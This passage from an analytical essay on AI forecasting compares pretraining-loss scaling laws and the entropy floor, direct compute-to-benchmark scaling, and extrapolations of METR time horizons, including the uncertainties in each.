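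A larger problem is that both studies tested chat models, whereas the scaling law predicts a model's loss before it is tuned for chat. Developers tune a chat model to be helpful and polite and to answer in a consistent format, which pulls its writing away from the text it learned to imitate. A practised reader may catch a chat model within a paragraph even if the pretrained model it came from would have gone undetected for pages. A good persona prompt can undo some of the tuning. These studies measure how recognisable a product is, which matters to teachers and editors, but they provide little evidence about the entropy floor.

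Comparing two pretrained models without the tuning would be a fairer test, and a constant slowdown would again cancel out. Going from Chinchilla's compute to 5 × 10^26 operations multiplies the predicted token count by 2.8 with the published constants (floor 1.69), 3.3 with the main refit (1.82) and 3.8 with the refit that keeps all the runs (1.89). An experiment would have to measure this ratio to within about 10% to choose between neighbouring floors.

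### Better models with the same loss

The forecasts depend on the link between loss and capability, which reinforcement learning and reasoning have weakened, whereas tuning weakens the link between loss and style. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a pretrained model for reaching correct answers, often after it has written out a long chain of intermediate steps. This makes the model better at mathematics and programming without making it better at predicting its training text.

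OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the loss of the company's pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

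The slow improvement in loss since GPT-4 is a problem for loss-based forecasts. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* many people found its February 2025 release disappointing.

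METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a human programmer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which he says is twice the estimate for GPT-5.2. That puts GPT-5.2 at around 6 hours, roughly 90 times GPT-4's time horizon, even though the two models have nearly the same pretraining loss.

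This makes the Direct Approach's compute requirement an even looser upper bound, and no adjustment to the entropy floor could account for the extra looseness.

### The case for loss, and its floor

OpenAI knows all this and still defends loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later techniques draw them out. He says GPT-4 could reason productively in steps before anyone trained models specifically to do it, and that this observation led to the reasoning models. A second argument is that GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while loss has remained informative. When OpenAI's researchers moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it started producing important results on open mathematical problems.

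This is a reasonable defence of loss as an indicator, but it doesn't give forecasters a target. OpenAI says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Its staff noticed the match between 0.76 and research mathematics afterwards.

OpenAI nonetheless names a window. It expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and it proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. This is an absolute loss target, as Branwen's was in 2020, and OpenAI lists an unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses. The table shows what that costs. It takes the middle of the window, 0.69, starts from 0.76, and borrows the refit's compute exponent of 0.178, which comes from different text and is only a rough guide for code:

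| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Reducible loss at 0.69 | Compute needed, as a multiple | Time at 5× more compute a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 7 months |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 5.8 | 13 months |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 25 | 2 years |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 290 | 3.5 years |
| 0.69 or more | 0.07 or less | none | no finite amount | never |

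Better algorithms would shorten all of these times. If we extend the steeper line that Cotra and colleagues fitted, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months, regardless of the assumed floor. But that line would reach zero loss in under five years, which OpenAI does not expect to be possible, so it has to flatten at some point.

The rows also differ in how much progress a loss of 0.69 represents. Reaching it removes 9% of the reducible loss if the floor is zero and 64% if the floor is 0.65. OpenAI similarly says that near the floor, progress on loss will appear to slow while each small gain corresponds to a larger jump in ability. If so, a limit at 0.69 would be much stricter or looser than its proponents intend, depending on the floor, which they don't know.

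The measurements have other problems. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase says OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in early 2026 is a measurement artefact. The blog doubts this but notes that the held-out sample is small. Loss trends within one company are easier to trust than comparisons between companies, which OpenAI accepts aren't yet possible.

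### From compute straight to benchmark scores

A forecaster who cares about capability can also leave loss out altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, the accuracy Q on each benchmark followed

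−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants fitted to that benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the score so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, which matches benchmarks that improve slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods by fitting each one to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicting the scores of runs up to 6.7 times that size. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average. The usual method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, was off by an average of 4.4 or 4.7 points, depending on the curve used in the second step. Loss itself tracked accuracy closely on every benchmark. They attribute the usual method's larger errors to compounding, because an error in the predicted loss grows when the second step converts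 it into a score. They also say that the two-step method often fits the smaller runs better, but in their results the direct formula fits those runs better on average too.

Krajewski and colleagues include no irreducible term in their formula. They reason that the floor on loss comes from the entropy of the text, whereas a perfect model would answer every question correctly. That is true only if every question has a correct recorded answer. They acknowledge that popular benchmarks contain ambiguous and mislabelled questions, and they offer a version that caps accuracy below 100%.

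A benchmark's ceiling affects the forecast in the same way as the entropy floor. Suppose a model scores 90%, the target is 94% and α is 0.3. If the ceiling is 100%, reaching the target takes about 6 times the compute. If faulty questions lower the ceiling to 95%, it takes about 230 times the compute, and if the ceiling is 94%, no amount is enough. The ceiling is easier to find than the entropy of internet text, because people can check the questions one by one.

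The direct method still leaves out post-training. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only pretraining checkpoints, and they warn that later tuning can change the scores. Their largest predictions are also for models with more than four orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4. A forecaster would still have to decide which benchmark score amounts to transformative AI.

### Time horizons

Many recent forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon instead of loss. The time horizon is measured on the finished system, so it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning and reasoning, and it has no obvious upper limit. METR found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

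Whitfill and colleagues tie this trend to compute. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers spend on experiments. Because the horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. This implies that the horizon follows a power law in effective compute.

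The test used two families of public models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share a training method. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, though the curves levelled off at the top. This may be partly because the Llama models all trained on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest. Using the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that would reach each model's loss raised the figure to 95%. The formula includes the entropy floor, but the floor appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

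One forecast based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, is that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years for 80% reliability. These dates assume that compute limits research on algorithms. If AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, the slowdown would matter less.

The assumed shape of the trend now affects forecasts much as the entropy floor affected older ones. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it reaches the required working year, or 2,000 hours, in about 52 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes about 71 months, and if each takes 10% less time, about 38. In the last case the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, much as an absolute loss target becomes unreachable at a high enough floor.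 The three trends are hard to tell apart from the data because they differ little over the first few doublings.

The required horizon corresponds to the loss target. Raising it from a working month of 167 hours to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, or about two years at the constant pace. The same choice has a larger effect in the Direct Approach, where multiplying the required k-performance by 12 adds seven orders of magnitude of compute under the published constants. The effect is smaller here because the horizon trend is already a trend in time, so no steep power law is needed to get from the requirement to a date.

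The starting point is also uncertain. Lee reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks hard enough to set an upper bound. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 26 months.

Critics doubt that a longer horizon shows what forecasters think it shows. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks can all be scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of human programmers. He thinks the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. It is still good evidence that models have improved at programming, since the choice of programmers can't easily explain a 90-fold gain. But forecasters of transformative AI need to know what a model with a one-year horizon could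 do in an ordinary workplace, and METR didn't design its tasks to measure that.
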